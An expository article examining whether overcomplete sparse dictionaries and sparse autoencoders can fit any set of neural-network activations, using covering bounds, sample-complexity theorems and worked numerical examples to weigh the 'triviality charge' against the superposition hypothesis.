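# Overcomplete dictionaries that can represent any set of activations sparsely

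## Sparse representation and the charge that it is always possible

A sparse representation of a vector is a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a longer list, called a dictionary. Neuroscientists used the idea well before anyone applied it to artificial networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) recounts that in 1996 Olshausen and Field explained the responses of certain cells in the visual cortex as the result of such a code, with few cells active at once.

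An activation is the vector of d numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one input token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers have repeatedly found dictionaries of far more than d atoms that can rebuild activations fairly well from a few atoms at a time. This seems to support the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active at once. The standing objection, here called the triviality charge, is that such a dictionary exists for any set of vectors, so finding one is no evidence of superposition. Whether the charge is right depends on d, the number m of atoms in the dictionary, the number k used to rebuild each vector, the number N of vectors, and how much error one tolerates.

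### One atom at a time in the plane

A dictionary gives a vector x a k-sparse representation if x ≈ c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ, where a₁, …, aₘ are the dictionary's atoms and at most k of the coefficients cᵢ are nonzero. The relative error ε² is the squared length of the difference between x and this sum, divided by the squared length of x. If x has d dimensions, the dictionary's overcompleteness is m/d, and the dictionary is overcomplete when m/d exceeds 1.

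Suppose d = 2, k = 1, and the only atoms are the two axis directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (3, 4) has squared length 25. Its best single atom is (0, 1) with coefficient 4, which leaves a residual of (3, 0), so ε² = 9/25 = 0.36. A third atom along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, gives (3.5, 3.5) with coefficient 7/√2 and reduces the error to 0.5/25 = 0.02. It doesn't reduce the error for (4, −3), which stays at 0.36. A fourth atom, (1, −1)/√2, reduces that error to 0.02.

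Nothing here depended on where the two vectors came from. An extra atom cannot make the best fit to any vector worse, since the sum is free to leave it out, and the fit improves for every vector that lies closer to the new atom than to the old ones. With one atom and the best coefficient, the error is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the vector and the atom's line. If m atoms lie at even spacing, no vector in the plane is more than 90°/m from the nearest line:

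| Atoms m | Largest angle | Worst error ε² | Average error, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 22.5° | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 9° | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.9° | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

If the coefficients can't be negative, each atom covers only one side of its line, so achieving the same errors takes twice as many atoms. The plane is also a misleading example because it needs so few atoms. At a fixed k, the number of atoms needed to achieve a given error for every vector grows exponentially with d, and the counting arguments against the charge start from this growth.

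Raising k is an easier way to get a perfect fit. With k = 2, any two of the four atoms above span the plane, so all six pairs rebuild (3, 4) exactly. One pair gives 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1); another takes 3√2 times the diagonal atom and adds (0, 1). Since all six fit perfectly, the fit gives no reason to prefer one. The same happens in any dimension once k reaches d. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) restricts its formula for how error falls with m and k to small k because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

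### What the superposition hypothesis adds

Every neural network's activations are vectors, and any vector in d dimensions can be written as a weighted sum of any d independent directions. Saying that activations are sums of directions therefore adds nothing unless the coefficients have to track something. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature, meaning roughly a property of the input such as the gender of a word, has its own direction, and if several features present together are represented by the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. They write that this "isn't a trivial claim", because there is no obvious reason to expect that structure in a network. Their familiar illustration is word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen".

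They also say that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because someone who can choose the features after seeing the activations can choose ones that fit.

Superposition is a further claim beyond linearity. If features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, but they can be nearly so. One active feature then looks like slight activity in many others, and the network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at a time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) names the same two key assumptions, more features than neurons and sparse activity. It then assumes that a sparse non-negative combination of dictionary vectors approximates the activations well. This is a legitimate assumption in a theory, but the triviality charge concerns what someone learns by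 checking it.

Elhage and colleagues knew the true features in their experiments because they had made them. In one experiment, they trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them, with a ReLU (a step that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, at angles that made them interfere. The sparse description is correct in this setting, but *Toy Models of Superposition* describes what carries over to real networks as very unclear, and nobody has a list of a real language model's features to compare with. The paper also warns that when features are less sparse than the scheme expects, one activation can have several possible reconstructions, as with the six pairs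 in the plane.

The hypothesis is about what a network represents, but the usual evidence for it is that a dictionary fits the network's activations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) says it is unclear how much the success of dictionary learning supports the hypothesis, even when people can interpret the atoms.

### Sparse autoencoders and the three numbers

The dictionaries in this dispute mostly come from sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. The encoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a fixed vector from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This produces m non-negative coefficients. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its atom and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder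 and decoder to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients, with k chosen in advance.

An encoder of this kind makes one pass and does not search through combinations of atoms. Bricken and colleagues wanted a weak encoder because they worried that stronger, iterative methods might recover features that the network cannot access. The charge is primarily about whether suitable atoms exist. But even if a dictionary contains an excellent set of k atoms for some vector, the encoder might not find it, so a theorem about what dictionaries can represent does not directly establish what an SAE will achieve.

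Researchers who train SAEs report the number of atoms, the average number active on an input (L0 in the literature, k here), and the explained variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula for the last:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and E is the average over the data. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The score is the dataset-wide counterpart of 1 − ε², but it is computed after subtracting the mean, and longer vectors count more.

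Their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, have 73,728 atoms for 2,304 dimensions, an overcompleteness of 32. They trained versions with between 80 and 320 active atoms and report an explained variance of about 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. At k = 160, this means using 0.2% of the atoms gets within roughly 23 degrees of the target, measured from the mean. That happens to be about the worst-case angle when using one atom out of four in the plane. Getting this close is much harder in 2,304 dimensions, though finding out how much harder takes some calculation.

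Researchers choose the number of atoms rather than discover it. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms to the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million atoms on GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the width of the dictionary from the unknown number of features. It cites a caution in the release notes of one large collection of SAEs that 30 million atoms would not establish that there are 30 million features. A lower error in a bigger dictionary also doesn't have to mean a better account of the network. In the table above, error fell with every row even though there was no network. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across different m is unfair, since more atoms make a low error easier to reach.

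### Three versions of the charge

"You can always find a sparse dictionary" might mean any of these:

1. For every finite set of N vectors, some dictionary represents each of them exactly with few atoms.
2. For every dimension d and every error ε² above zero, some finite dictionary represents every vector in the space with k atoms and an error of at most ε².
3. The dictionaries that researchers actually train, at their actual m and k, would fit any other collection of vectors about as well as they fit activations.

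Any finite set of activations can be represented sparsely by a dictionary that contains a copy of each one. Since the dictionary is chosen after the data, the natural reply is to compare the number of atoms, m, with the number of activations, N, and to test the dictionary on activations it was not fitted to. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, about 61,000 for each atom in their largest dictionary, so it could not have contained a copy of each activation.

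It is also true that some dictionary can sparsely represent every vector in the space. Testing on fresh data does not answer this claim, because such a dictionary works for any data, including data collected after it was built. The example in the plane shows how to build one for k = 1. One can still ask how large m must be for the given d, k and ε².

The claim about dictionaries in actual use would be the damaging one, and it does not follow from the other two. It concerns dictionaries of particular sizes and could be false. It also depends on what "any other collection" means. Isotropic noise, which consists of random vectors with no preferred direction, is the hardest to fit. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a dictionary can exploit that without finding any features. A fairer comparison is therefore with noise that has the same mean and covariance as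 the activations and no other structure. An SAE might fit activations much better than isotropic noise but only slightly better than this matched noise.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values, and these reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. This casts doubt on explained variance as proof that training found the right atoms. But the experiment used real activations, so it doesn't test whether sparse representation is always possible. Such a dictionary might also fit noise, or activations might just be easy to fit.

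The charge has persisted because the superposition hypothesis itself keeps changing. People often state it without fixing what a feature is, how many there are, or what error would count against it, so a defender can explain away any result. If the error is too high, the defender can say the dictionary was too small. If an atom means nothing to a human reader, the network must have concepts that humans lack, and if a structure fits no single direction, "feature" can be defined more loosely. A weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, has good support and needs only a few examples. More examples of the same sort do little to support the strong version, that networks compute only with such directions. A mechanism that plainly contributes to the network's computation and does not break up into directions would refute the strong version. Claims of sparse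 decomposability should be refutable too, which requires stating m, k, d and ε² and asking what would have failed to fit.

### Three positions

One response is to accept in full that the fit is trivial and that finding it in a network shows nothing about the network. Gao and colleagues grant this for a limiting case. They note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its atoms densely through the space, "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting". They conclude that a better trade-off between sparsity and error is not the goal in itself, but they do not conclude that their finite dictionaries would fit any set of activations.

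Another position is that the limit is irrelevant because the fit could have failed at the sizes in use. As evidence for this, the same paper reports that unstructured noise is substantially harder to model and that extra atoms barely reduce the error. If that holds at the relevant m and k, the charge about dictionaries in use is wrong for noise of that kind. It would still not settle how activations compare with covariance-matched noise.

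The third position is that the case for a dictionary never rested on a good fit. Bricken and colleagues leave room for this position. They suppose that a sparse dictionary exists, then ask separately whether one can say when each atom is active, what it does downstream, and how much of the layer's function the atoms explain. They stay agnostic on whether a network is composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features.

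This last position is compatible with the second, though people on both sides sometimes argue as if it were not. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a thought experiment in which both hold. In it, some activations lie along a single curve winding through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 atoms can approximate the curve well with very few atoms active, each covering a short segment. This fit is not trivial, because it depends on structure in the data. But the network's later layers use 100 directions of their own, coarse along most of the curve and fine where the computation needs precision. Most of the 500 atoms would then match none of the 100 directions, and we could not tell this from the activations alone.

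## Fitting the data exactly with one atom per data point

Any N activations can be represented exactly by a dictionary whose atoms are those same activations. The dictionary then has m = N atoms, and each activation equals 1 times its own atom, so k = 1 and the error is zero. In matrix form, X = DA, where the columns of X are the activations, the columns of D are the atoms and A contains the coefficients. Here D = X and A is the identity matrix. This works for any X, whether its columns are activations, pixel values or random numbers, and in any dimension. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) mentions in passing the extreme case where the dictionary includes all possible signals, so that each signal represents itself without distortion.

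An SAE could do this too. Its encoder and decoder would both use the copied activations, scaled to unit length, and it would keep only the largest coefficient. An activation's inner product with a unit vector is largest when the two point the same way, so the largest coefficient would be the one for the activation's own copy, and it would equal the activation's length.

Using one atom per data point fails on new data. In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) call this an obvious algorithm and say its performance on unseen signals "is likely to disappoint". Suppose the dictionary holds copies of (3, 4) and (4, −3), the two vectors from the earlier example. Those vectors have zero error, while the new vector (5, 0) has an error of 0.36 even with the better of the two atoms.

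Comparing tokens with atoms also rules out copying in more recent SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained their 73,728 atoms on 500 million tokens, about 6,800 per atom. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes SAEs for the same model that have 65,536 atoms and were trained on a billion tokens, about 15,000 per atom. If every atom in the first of these SAEs copied one activation, the SAE would fit about one activation in 6,800 exactly, and its error on the others would depend on how close they were to a copied one.

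### Cluster centres and mixtures of data points

A milder version of copying lets several activations share an atom. The k-means algorithm chooses m centres and assigns each data point to the nearest one, aiming to make the total squared distance small. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write this as dictionary learning in which each point has a single coefficient, fixed at 1. Vainsencher and colleagues treat k-means as close to dictionary learning with k = 1, which differs only in letting the coefficient vary. They describe dictionary learning with larger k as clustering in which several locations represent each signal. When m = N, every point can be its own centre, and k-means becomes copying.

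When r orthogonal unit vectors share an atom, the best atom points along their mean and captures 1/r of their total squared length. The error is therefore 0.5 with two vectors per atom and 0.9 with ten. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so k-means fits isotropic noise badly as soon as a few points have to share each centre. If it fits a dataset well with thousands of points per centre, the points must already have been bunched together, which is not true of all data.

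Another variant keeps all the data points as atoms but rebuilds each one from the others. Elhamifar and Vidal developed this into a clustering method, and *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) explains the reasoning. If the data lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, a point in a q-dimensional subspace can be written as a weighted sum of q other points from that subspace. Ideally, the number of nonzero coefficients then equals the subspace's dimension, and the chosen points identify the point's cluster.

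Sparse subspace clustering represents each data point as a sparse combination of the other points. It forces the diagonal of the coefficient matrix to zero, because otherwise each point would be represented by itself. *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (2020) lists the resulting identity matrix among the "trivial solutions" that such methods have to avoid. With the diagonal set to zero, a sparse exact fit is no longer guaranteed. For isotropic noise in d dimensions, reconstructing a point exactly takes d other points, which is no sparser than using an ordinary basis. Points that share a low-dimensional subspace need far fewer. The dictionary is still nearly as large as the dataset, but whether it gives sparse representations now depends on the data.

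Fel and colleagues built an SAE with too few atoms to copy every data point. Each atom is a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Learning a weight for every data point is infeasible when there are more than 10⁸ of them, so they first used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 centres and then averaged those. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from its average. On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version explained 89.34% of the variance, compared with 89.52% for an ordinary SAE that keeps the k largest coefficients. It was also much more consistent across training runs. The average cosine similarity between paired atoms from different runs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for the ordinary SAE.

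So atoms made by averaging data points can fit about as well as atoms that are free to point anywhere, and the quality of the fit can't be used to tell which kind a dictionary has. The ordinary SAE's atoms were still much farther from real data points than the relaxed version's (0.551 versus 0.060 on the paper's distance score), so the similar fit doesn't imply that ordinary SAEs copy data. Building atoms from data doesn't guarantee a good fit, since convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also averages data points, explained only 55.48% of the variance.

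Requiring the atoms to be averages of the centres also does little to restrict their direction. Fel and colleagues standardised their data to have a mean of zero, so the centres surround the origin, and suitable averages of them can point in any direction they span. The learned atoms stay near the data partly because of where training starts and how it proceeds.

### How many atoms it takes to fit a fresh vector

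Copying the data points into the dictionary works on new data only if nearly every new vector lies close to some atom. For isotropic noise and k = 1, one can calculate how many atoms this takes.

Let the vector and the atom both have unit length. As in the plane, an angle θ between them gives an error of sin²θ, which is at most ε² when sin θ ≤ ε. The directions that satisfy this form two caps on the unit sphere, one around the atom and one around its opposite. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions and each cap has a radius of roughly ε, so the share of the surface that the caps cover shrinks like ε^(d−1). Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, give the exact share and the following upper limit:

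share covered by one atom < 2ε^(d−1) / √(2π(d − 1)(1 − ε²))

Even if no caps overlap, m atoms cover at most m times this share. Covering the whole sphere therefore takes at least

m > ½ √(2π(d − 1)(1 − ε²)) · (1/ε)^(d−1)

At ε² = 0.15, roughly the error of the fully trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the area argument gives these minimum sizes:

| Dimension d | Least number of atoms, k = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
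| 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 18,500 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁴¹ |
| 2,304 | 3 × 10⁹⁵⁰ |

In the last row, the factor (1/ε)^(d−1) is about 10⁹⁴⁹, and the square-root term accounts for the rest. Requiring non-negative coefficients again doubles the numbers. A dictionary of 73,728 atoms could fit fewer than one in 10⁹⁴⁵ isotropic vectors this well, whatever directions its atoms point in.

Information theory gives the same answer more intuitively. Choosing one of m atoms conveys log₂ m bits. Jeong and Kim point out that the k = 1 problem is essentially Shannon's rate-distortion problem of how accurately a given number of bits can describe a random signal. In d dimensions, when d is large, the smallest achievable error is about m^(−2/d). An error of 0.15 in 2,304 dimensions requires about 3,150 bits, but choosing one of 73,728 atoms conveys only about 16, which is enough to reduce the error from 1 to 0.99. If the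 training vectors were isotropic noise, a dictionary containing all 500 million of them would have zero training error, but its error on new vectors would be about 0.98.

Real activations are easier to fit than isotropic noise. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the best dictionary for any other distribution succeeds at least as often as the best dictionary for an isotropic one. The table also covers only one atom per vector. With k atoms, the exponent drops from d − 1 to roughly d/k, which changes the numbers enormously and requires a separate count. With one atom, any dictionary that a computer could hold will fail on fresh isotropic noise, however well it fits the noise it was built from.

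### What the sample-complexity bounds guarantee

A dictionary too small to copy its training data may still fit that data partly by chance. Sample complexity bounds for dictionary learning limit how much of the fit can be due to chance. Vainsencher and colleagues assume that the data are unit vectors drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They measure error as the length of the residual left by the best k-sparse sum, which is ε rather than ε², and compare the average error over N training vectors with the expected error on a new one. They bound the gap between the two for all dictionaries at once, because no known algorithm always finds the best dictionary.

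For one dictionary fixed in advance, the average over N vectors is very unlikely to be far from the expected value. There are infinitely many dictionaries, but a finite set of them is enough to approximate the error of every other one. A dictionary contains d·m numbers, so the size of this finite set grows exponentially with d·m. Adding up the chances of failure over the whole set gives a gap of at most

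√( d·m·ln(4k√N / (1 − δ)) / 2N )

plus two terms that are negligible here. The number δ limits how much the atoms may overlap. For any atom, the absolute inner products with any k − 1 others must add up to no more than δ, which must be below 1.

The bound depends mainly on how N compares with d·m, so the number of tokens per atom can be misleading. If m = N, then d·m/N = d and the bound is useless, which is correct because using the data points as atoms does fail on fresh data. For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, d·m is about 170 million, so 500 million tokens is fewer than three per learned number in the dictionary. Even for k = 1, the bound on the gap is about 1.4, while the error can't exceed 1. For k = 160, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take well over 100 billion tokens.

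The condition on overlap fails as well. Two random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute inner product of about 0.017, so 159 such products add up to about 2.6. A companion theorem by Vainsencher and colleagues doesn't need this condition and limits the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of their number, but it depends on d·m in the same way.

*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to k-means, non-negative factorisations, many penalties on the coefficients, and data that don't have unit length. The gap shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), and for an unrestricted dictionary its size again depends on d·m. If each atom has only s nonzero entries, the gap is smaller, because s·m replaces d·m apart from a logarithmic factor. If an algorithm finds the dictionary with the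 lowest training error, its expected error on fresh data exceeds that of the best possible dictionary by at most twice the gap. At the sizes above, for vectors of at most unit length, the paper's constants put the gap at 1.8 or more, although the error itself can't exceed 0.5.

These theorems show that memorisation stops mattering once there is enough data, and how the amount needed grows with the size of the dictionary. They don't guarantee that SAEs of current size haven't memorised their training data, but that isn't evidence that they have, since the bounds must hold for the worst dictionary and the worst distribution. For a particular SAE, it is simpler to measure the error on fresh text. The dictionary is then fixed before the test data arrive, so the bound no longer depends on d·m. With a million independent test vectors of unit length, the measured average error would be more than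 0.0015 below the true average at most 1% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so the test would need more than a million, but text is easy to get. If training goes through the data only once, each batch is new to the SAE, so the training error just before each update is also a reasonable test.

### Atoms that tile a curved surface

The number of atoms in the table above grows exponentially because the vectors could point anywhere on a surface of d − 1 dimensions. If the activations lie near a curved surface of only q dimensions, q replaces d − 1, however large d is. For example, a circle of activations centred on the origin in 2,304-dimensional space needs only four atoms at ε² = 0.15, or eight with non-negative coefficients. By the count for one atom at a time, 73,728 atoms with non-negative coefficients could be enough to cover a sphere of up to nine dimensions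 at that error, but not ten.

The objection that sparse fits are trivial can be restated so that passing the held-out test doesn't answer it. Atoms can tile the surface, each covering a small patch, and they will fit new activations as well as old ones because the new ones lie on the same surface. But the patches need not correspond to anything the network represents separately, and one could get a lower error by using twice as many smaller patches. The 500 atoms along a winding curve in Apollo Research's thought experiment are an example. This version of the objection doesn't apply to all data, since isotropic noise has no such surface.

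Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that training can produce such tilings. They use "feature manifold" to mean a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of varying along one direction. They trained SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients to reconstruct points on a circle. In SAEs with more atoms, each atom was active on a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms.

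The loss kept falling because extra atoms reduce the penalty, even though four atoms along the positive and negative axes are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. A point halfway between two axes needs coefficients of about 0.71 on both, which sum to 1.41. With an atom pointing straight at it, the same point needs a single coefficient of 1.

Michaud and colleagues then model how tiling affects the rest of the dictionary, assuming that each atom is used for exactly one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is the sum over features of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ atoms. If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one atom per feature is enough. The best dictionary of m atoms then covers the m most common features, and a larger dictionary covers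 more features.

Suppose one common feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^(−β) when n atoms tile it, and the frequency of the i-th other feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). An extra atom reduces the loss in proportion to n^(−(1+β)) if it goes on the manifold, and in proportion to i^(−(1+α)) if it represents the next rare feature. The best dictionary balances the two, so the number of features it finds grows as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1, and tiling takes up a growing share of the atoms. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and β well below that, a dictionary of 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so atoms all tiled a single manifold.

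That simulation solves the allocation problem numerically and involves no trained SAE. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong, since features in real networks are not perpendicular and atoms often mix them. Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, which are unknown for language models. Heavy tiling should leave many atoms with a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues compared the similarity of nearest neighbours in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences, but they leave open whether real SAEs tile this way.

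They also found a case where their SAEs did not tile the manifold. When the distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2 instead of staying at 1, the loss levelled off after a few atoms. They call this arguably their most important observation, because real manifolds may pose no problem for larger SAEs if their distance from the origin varies in the same way.

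## Random dictionaries that represent almost every vector

No practical number of single atoms can cover a high-dimensional sphere, but sums of several atoms require far fewer atoms, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of atoms. If k is a fifth of d, about 54 random atoms per dimension are enough to represent almost any vector with an error of 0.1. Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE had 256 atoms per dimension, so some universal dictionaries are no larger than those researchers train.

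### Recovering a sparse vector and approximating an arbitrary one

Compressed sensing solves a different problem, though people often confuse it with this result. Suppose an unknown list of m numbers has only k nonzero entries, and an instrument records d weighted sums of the list, with d much smaller than m. Normally d equations cannot determine m unknowns, but they can if the list is sparse enough. For random Gaussian weights, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites the standard estimate that d on the order of k ln(m/k) is enough.

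The confusion is understandable because compressed sensing is part of the history of the superposition hypothesis. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how safety researchers borrowed compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. Under the hypothesis, the features are the unknown sparse list and the activation is the record of d sums. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves theorems of this kind. It starts from a sparse list of active features and shows that, for suitable dictionaries, a simple readout finds them with high probability if their expected number is at most of order d/log m.

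All of these theorems assume that the sparse list exists. For Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with 73,728 atoms and k = 160, k ln(m/k) is about 980, well below the 2,304 dimensions. If activations were sums of 160 out of 73,728 random directions, 2,304 numbers might be enough to identify which 160, depending on the constant. But the estimate is not evidence that activations are such sums.

The triviality charge, by contrast, is that even an arbitrary vector, with no sparse list behind it, is nearly equal to a combination of some k atoms. Mulayoff and Michaeli explain the difference by treating the dictionary as a matrix with d rows and m columns. In compressed sensing, the question is how few rows still allow someone to recover every sparse list uniquely. Mulayoff and Michaeli ask how many columns it takes for every vector to be close to a combination of k of them, which need not be unique.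 They ask this partly for a reason close to the charge itself, which is that someone who trains a dictionary on a particular class of signals should want to know when it has become large enough to represent everything else too.

Jeong and Kim call recovery and approximation dual problems. Recovery aims to find the true sparse list, so it fails if a second list fits equally well. Approximation has no true representation to find, and a good dictionary should offer several of similar quality. Recovery therefore requires k ln(m/k) to be small compared with d, while representing every vector accurately requires it to be large. Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction for SAEs, warning that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without identifying the underlying directions.

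### What one set of k atoms captures

The best approximation to a vector x from a fixed set of k atoms is its projection onto the subspace they span. The error is the share of x's squared length that lies outside the subspace. If x is isotropic, rotating the space changes nothing, so one can rotate it until the subspace consists of the first k coordinates. The share captured is then

(x₁² + … + xₖ²) / (x₁² + … + x_d²)

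where the coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers. This ratio follows the Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2) distribution. Its mean is k/d, because every coordinate contributes equally on average, and it rarely strays far from the mean when d is large.

For d = 100 and k = 20, a fixed set of 20 atoms captures 20% of a vector's squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. An error of 0.1 requires capturing at least 90%, which is more than 12 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³².

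Choosing the atoms after seeing the vector helps a great deal, even with no overcompleteness at all. If the dictionary contains just the 100 coordinate axes, keeping the 20 largest coordinates captures about 65% of a typical isotropic vector. (A vector whose coordinates are all equal still loses 80%, and Mulayoff and Michaeli show that this is the worst case.)

There are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ ways to choose 20 atoms from 5,400 random ones. Each set has a probability of 8 × 10⁻³² of fitting a given vector with an error of 0.1 or less, so on average roughly 10²⁵ sets fit, far more than the "several alternative representations" Jeong and Kim mention.

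An average like this doesn't prove that a typical dictionary contains even one good set, because the sets share atoms. If one atom points almost straight at x, every set that includes it is more likely to be good. A few dictionaries could therefore have enormously many good sets and raise the average while most dictionaries have none. The existence proofs have to account for this possibility.

### One atom from each block

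Mulayoff and Michaeli avoid the problem by analysing a slightly worse dictionary. They split the d coordinates into k blocks of d/k coordinates each and give every block its own m/k atoms, which are zero outside that block. They also require each representation to use exactly one atom from each block. The total squared error is then the sum of the squared errors in the blocks, so they can treat each block separately, as the task of fitting a vector in d/k dimensions with one atom.

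The fraction of directions that one atom covers within a block shrinks like ε^(d/k−1) instead of ε^(d−1), by the earlier count with spherical caps. The number of atoms required therefore grows only like (1/ε)^(d/k−1).

At k/d = 0.2, each block has five coordinates. An atom in five dimensions approximates about one direction in 258 with an error of at most 0.1. With 54 atoms per dimension, a block has 270 atoms, so on average about one is close enough to a given direction. Some blocks will have no such atom, and others will have one that fits much better than necessary. This doesn't matter if there are many blocks, because the total error is a weighted average of the errors in the blocks and varies less as k grows. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that the average is at most 0.1 when the atoms are random Gaussian vectors within their blocks.

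Their Theorem 4 states the general result. If d/k is a whole number, then as d grows with k/d fixed, the probability of representing a random vector with an error of at most ε² tends to 1 at an overcompleteness of

m/d = √(π/2 · (1 − ε²(d−k)/(d+k))) · √(k/d) · (1/ε)^(d/k−1)

For k/d = 0.2 and ε² = 0.1, the three factors are 1.21, 0.447 and 100, and their product is 54. The probability is for isotropic vectors, which are the hardest case. A dictionary of the same size is therefore enough for any other distribution, though it may have to contain different vectors.

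Theorem 2 concerns a single dictionary that works for every vector without exception. The atoms in each block must now cover the whole sphere in d/k dimensions, leaving no gaps, so averaging across blocks no longer helps. Mulayoff and Michaeli use a known bound on how efficiently caps can cover a sphere and find that, if k divides d and is at most d/3, an overcompleteness of

m/d = 12 · ln(d/k) · √(d/k) · (1/ε)^(d/k−1)

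is always enough. The constant 12 is a ceiling that covers all cases. With the exact constant for k/d = 0.2 and ε² = 0.1, the requirement is about 3,000 atoms per dimension. The exponent is the same as in Theorem 4, so most of the cost comes from representing typical vectors and a further factor of about 55 takes care of the exceptions.

The block structure doesn't worsen the exponent, which is the same in the paper's impossibility theorems. Mulayoff and Michaeli also simulated ordinary Gaussian dictionaries in 1,600 dimensions, again at k/d = 0.2 and ε² = 0.1, using a greedy algorithm to choose the atoms. The success rate was nearly zero in smaller dictionaries, then climbed steeply towards 1 at an overcompleteness between the lower and upper bounds, so 54 atoms per dimension is more than necessary.

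### How fast the requirement grows

The numbers at k/d = 0.2 are manageable because the exponent d/k − 1 is only 4. At the same error of 0.1, the two theorems give these sufficient numbers of atoms per dimension:

| k/d | Almost every vector | Every vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7 | 210 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.05 | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Halving k/d from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of atoms needed for typical vectors by about 220, and halving k/d again multiplies that number by about 70,000. At k/d = 0.05 in 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary would need about two trillion atoms.

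Greater accuracy requires far fewer additional atoms than greater sparsity. At k/d = 0.2, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the requirement from 54 to 220 atoms per dimension, and reducing it to 0.01 raises it to about 5,600. Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that universal sparse representation is practical only at moderate sparsity, but can then be fairly accurate. The ratio k/d therefore matters far more to the triviality charge than the exact error reported. Showing that k is a tiny fraction of m doesn't establish that representations are sparse in the relevant sense. In the example with 5,400 atoms, each vector uses only 0.4% of the dictionary, yet the dictionary still fits noise.

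### Random dictionaries in data compression

Information theorists reached a similar conclusion while studying data compression. A sparse regression code describes a vector by naming a few columns of a random matrix, which the receiver adds up. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan and Tatikonda, 2014) studies a version whose matrix has independent Gaussian entries and is divided into k sections of B columns each. Each approximation uses one column from every section, as in the block construction, but here the columns extend over all d coordinates. The coefficients all equal the same positive constant, so only the choice of columns can vary.

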